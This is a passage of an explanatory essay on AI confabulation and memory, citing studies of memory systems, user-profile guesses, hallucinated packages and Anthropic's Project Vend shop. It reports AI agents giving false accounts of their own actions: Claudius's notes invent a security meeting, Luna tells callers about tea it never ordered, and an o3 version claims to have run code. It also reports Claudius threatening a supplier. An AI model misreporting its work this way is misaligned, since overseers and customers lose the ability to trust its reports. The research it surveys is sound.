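| MemOS | 74% | 45% | 62% | 67% |

Memobase left out most of the assistant's unconfirmed remarks, but it also missed most of the facts. MemOS stored the most facts and gave the best answers, but it also saved more than half of the unconfirmed remarks as though they were true. When the researchers added irrelevant conversation, MemOS saved 71% of them. No system scored above 62% for the accuracy of its stored memories.

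Most failures to update a fact happened because the system had never stored the original. Storage errors therefore affect every later stage, and a user who sees only a wrong answer can't tell which stage caused it. The ranking deserves some caution because several of the researchers work for the company that makes MemOS, and because GPT-4o, by then an old model, both wrote the answers and judged the results. Newer systems may do better.

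### Guesses about the user

An assistant can also invent facts about a user without mishearing anything. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, such as a job and a hobby. They then gave the models tasks such as choosing a birthday present, writing a dating profile or describing the person's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted nearly 144,000 claims by whether the three facts supported them. A human judge checked 400 of these and agreed with it on that question 95% of the time.

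Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims went beyond what the facts supported. The rate was 27% for birthday presents, where a model could suggest climbing equipment for a climber, and 58% for descriptions of homes. Part of this comes from the request, since nobody can describe a person's home from only a job, a hobby and a cat without making something up. A user who asks for a description may also be happy with a guess.

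The models were much more careful when asked to list what they could infer about the person and give their evidence. The judge then rejected only 0.7% to 4.6% of their inferences. So they could often separate supported claims from guesses, but they didn't when writing a dating profile.

Sun and colleagues also had each model check its own writing. Qwen3-8B reported that 13% of its claims were unsupported, while the judge's figure was 49%. Kimi-K2.5 reported 58%, and the judge's figure was 43%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, though with so few models this could be chance. Self-checks were more useful for comparing a model's own answers with each other. On the pairs measure, the models scored between 0.58 and 0.83 at identifying which of their answers had more unsupported claims than usual.

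In a small pilot, the researchers then let the models keep notes on two invented people over eight rounds of conversation. The number of attributes GPT-5.5 inferred rose from about 19 to 125. It wrote that one person had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept the note after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The researchers had told the models to keep earlier notes, which encouraged this, and two people are too few for a reliable estimate. But no contradiction from either person led a model to withdraw an inference.

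Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each note as something the user said, something the model inferred from evidence, or something it generated without evidence. These labels would keep the information that ordinary notes lose, but they would still depend on the model judging its own inference correctly when it writes the note.

### How one stored error leads to others

A stored guess does the most damage when a model later reads it as fact. Suppose an assistant guesses that a woman is vegetarian and saves this without labeling it a guess. A month later it suggests three vegetarian restaurants. She picks one, and the assistant notes that she enjoys vegetarian food. The second note exists only because of the first, so it adds no evidence, even though the two seem to support each other. Similarly, the colleague who agreed with whatever another woman said about the date of a meeting added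 no evidence.

This can happen within a single answer. In "How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues asked models questions such as whether 9,677 is prime. GPT-4 answered that it wasn't and gave 13 as a factor. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 doesn't divide 9,677. GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false justifications as wrong when the researchers asked about them separately. It could have avoided most of these errors, but it had already given an answer and then produced a justification to fit it.

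Whether errors build up also depends on how often the system removes them. Suppose it adds 10 unfounded notes each session and deletes a share *r* of those it already has. The total levels off at 10/*r* notes, when deletions equal additions. That is 500 notes if it deletes 2% a session and about 13 if it deletes 75%. In the pilot, the five models that built up notes fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% each round, while two others removed 70% or more. Deleting notes at random also removes true ones, so a system needs a way to find the false ones.

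In "How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents" (2025), Zidi Xiong and colleagues found that agents tend to repeat what they did in a stored example when a new task resembles it. If the example contains a mistake, the agent repeats the mistake and may save the result as another example. Agents did better when the system was selective about which results it added and deleted. So stored errors are most likely to cause new ones when the system often retrieves them, no longer has their source, and doesn't check them against independent evidence.

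### The shopkeeper in the blue blazer

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. The full history of the shop wouldn't fit in its context window, so it was given a way to keep notes.

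On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee said so, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. During the same exchanges, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it said that it would deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

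Claudius eventually noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting with the security team that never took place. According to the notes, the team said someone had modified Claudius as a joke to make it believe it was a person. Claudius gave employees this explanation and then stopped claiming to be a person.

The notes therefore didn't correct the false claim, and they added a false explanation for it. Anyone who later relied on them would have found a coherent account of something that never happened. Throughout the episode, Claudius's instructions also said that it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs did the physical work. Anthropic says it doesn't fully understand what caused the episode or how it ended, so this single case can't show that missing memory was to blame.

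A body would provide an immediate check on a claim to be wearing a red tie, because the speaker could look down. But patients who deny that an arm is paralysed can look at the arm too, and Claudius's instructions already contradicted its claim. In both cases, the available evidence didn't change what the speaker said.

Claudius also had trouble with more ordinary lessons. An employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all the shop's customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

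Anthropic published a second report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), in December. Claudius now ran on newer models, could look up customer records and could always see what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic also prompted it to check prices and delivery times with research tools before making an offer. It ran the shop much better, and Anthropic says requiring these checks was among the changes that helped most. But several things changed at once, and Anthropic doesn't say in the report whether the confusion about having a body ever came back.

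A supervisor helped much less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, another agent running on the same underlying model, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Anthropic says the two agents shared many blind spots. Claudius was also still easy to mislead. When an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, Claudius accepted the claim.

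Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how the project led to AI-run shops and cafes within a year. One is Andon Market in San Francisco, managed by an agent called Luna. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it for months while an employee kept arriving late. The note was correct and still in storage, but Luna applied the policy only after Andon Labs told it to search its own memory.

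Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna also told callers it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop doesn't sell tea. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) describes Luna's false statements about its own actions as lying. Calling them lies implies that Luna had accurate information about what it had done and meant to mislead people. Without evidence of that, confabulation seems at least as likely.

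### A memoir with and without the records

If missing information causes confabulation, giving a model the right records should reduce it. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) describes an unusual test. In 2025, the author Heather Renze used several OpenAI models to draft a book of 366 daily reflections, each built around a memory from her own life. She later had AI agents compare every memory with her published memoirs, talks and other records.

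The records confirmed the central scene in 12 of the 366 entries. The other 96.7% failed the check, but the records contradicted only 19 entries (5.2%). Most of the rest put real places, people or employers into scenes that nobody could confirm, and some of those scenes may have happened without leaving a record.

The contradicted claims included children she doesn't have and a serious car accident in adulthood. She had been in a serious accident, but as a teenager. C, the man in the London hospital, likewise moved a real job forward by thirty years.

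The models had little chance of describing her life accurately, because their documented inputs were a template that called for a personal story, two sample entries that contained some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. A ghostwriter with the same instructions would have had to ask her or make things up.

Renze therefore ran the task again with newer models on 60 of the days. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 produced no confirmed scenes from the original inputs. She then gave GPT-5.4 relevant excerpts from her records and told it to use only what they supported and to say when it didn't know. Even then, only 10 of the 60 scenes passed.

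The results concern one person, and AI models made nearly all the judgements. When two other AI raters checked samples of the original entries, they agreed at least 95% of the time on whether a scene passed, but much less often on how it had failed. An AI model also drafted the paper. Outside reviewers caught a mistake in an earlier version, which stated that only people had assigned the labels.

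### Search and retrieval

Retrieval helps more when the question has a published answer. In 2024, GPT-4o got 38% of SimpleQA questions right and 61% wrong without looking anything up. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a version with web search got 90% right, so at most 10% were wrong.

Some of the later improvement has come from models using search better. In August 2025, OpenAI tested models with web access on typical ChatGPT requests. GPT-5 made a major factual error in 4.8% of its answers when it reasoned first, compared with 22% for OpenAI's earlier model o3. These figures come from a company testing its own products.

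Outside researchers have found higher error rates on harder subjects. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from four AI assistants. They found serious accuracy problems in 20% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. In "Hallucination-Free?" (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that retrieve real cases and statutes. The tools still gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Sometimes a tool cited a real case that didn't support its claim, an error readers will miss if they only check that the case exists.

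Retrieved text can even make a model less likely to answer "I don't know". In "Sufficient Context" (2025), Hailey Joren and colleagues tested Gemma, one of Google's open models. The model answered 10% of the questions wrongly when it had no documents, and 66% when it had documents that didn't contain enough information to answer. Perhaps the documents made the subject seem familiar, much as Karpathy's name did when a model invented an answer about his papers.

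Most of these figures come from models that companies have since replaced, and the rates may well be lower now. But GPT-5.4 wrote unsupported scenes even when given Renze's records, so models can still fail to stick to a source.

### Running code

Programmers can often test a model's claim by running code. In "We Have a Package for You!" (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write hundreds of thousands of pieces of code. The code often relied on packages, which are ready-made software that a program downloads. On average, 5% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 22% for open models.

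When the researchers repeated requests that had produced an invented package, 43% of the invented names came up again in all ten attempts. Checking whether a model gives the same answer each time would miss these errors, but trying to install the package usually reveals them at once.

Even that test can mislead. Security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a package that didn't exist, so he published an empty one under that name. The installation then worked, although the package did nothing. People downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. A criminal could have filled it with harmful code.

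A model may also claim to have run a test when it hasn't. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reported in April 2025 that an early version of o3 often did this when it had no tool for running code. It once said it had done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that missing memory is partly responsible. The model reasons privately before answering, and the software then removes this reasoning from the context window. If the user later asks how it got the answer, the model no longer has the record and produces a plausible story instead. If the researchers are right, keeping the record might prevent some of these errors. But Claudius confabulated about itself even with accurate instructions in its context window.

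### Training on answers that software can check

Developers increasingly train models on problems where software can check the result, such as mathematics and programming. The model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The changes are stored in the model's weights, so this training is the closest a model comes to learning permanently from its own mistakes.

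Reinforcement finetuning makes models better at solving the kinds of problems they train on, but it doesn't necessarily make them invent less. On a set of questions about public figures, OpenAI found that o1 gave false answers 16% of the time and its successor o3 33%. OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong. In "The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning" (2025), Linxin Song and colleagues found that this training could make models decline unanswerable questions over 80% less often. The models had learned to treat every problem as answerable. When about 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, the models largely recovered the ability to decline.

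Another remedy is to reward accurate confidence. Mehul Damani and colleagues do this in "Beyond Binary Rewards" (2025) by asking the model to state its confidence *q* along with its answer. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average reward is highest when *q* = *p*. For example, suppose it has a 60% chance of being right. If it says 60%, it earns on average 0.6 − (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) = 0.36. If it says 100%, it earns only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Ordinary training would give it 0.6 in either case, so it would have no reason to say that it was unsure.

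On one set of questions, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. The method needs a known answer to every training question, so researchers can't apply it directly to claims that nobody can check.

### Whether tools can replace a body

A failed program test can correct a model much as reaching for an object and missing corrects a child. When a model predicts that code will run and the computer returns an error, the model can change the code and try again. For claims about software, this check is at least as good as the child's. Search tools can also give a model many facts that a body can't discover by moving around, such as the date of the Battle of Waterloo.

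A body still has the advantage that many of its corrections arrive unprompted. A man who thinks a glass door is open finds out when he walks into it. A model usually has to search or run a test to find its mistake, and it is least likely to do so when it is confidently wrong. Developers can use software to require the check, as Anthropic did with Claudius's prices, but only for mistakes that somebody has anticipated.

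A check helps a model in later conversations only if the result is saved in its notes or used in its next round of training. A person who walks into a glass door, by contrast, will probably remember it without anyone deciding to store the lesson.

Neither a search tool nor a robot's body can recover an event that left no trace, such as a heron's unseen visit to a lock gate. A robot with lasting memory that had passed the gate at the time could have recorded the visit, if it stored its camera footage separately from its inferences.

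A model's own actions should be among the easiest things to check, because software can log them as they happen. An order for tea would normally leave a record with the supplier or the bank. Luna could have checked those records before telling callers what it had bought. They would have been better evidence than its notes because Luna didn't write them.
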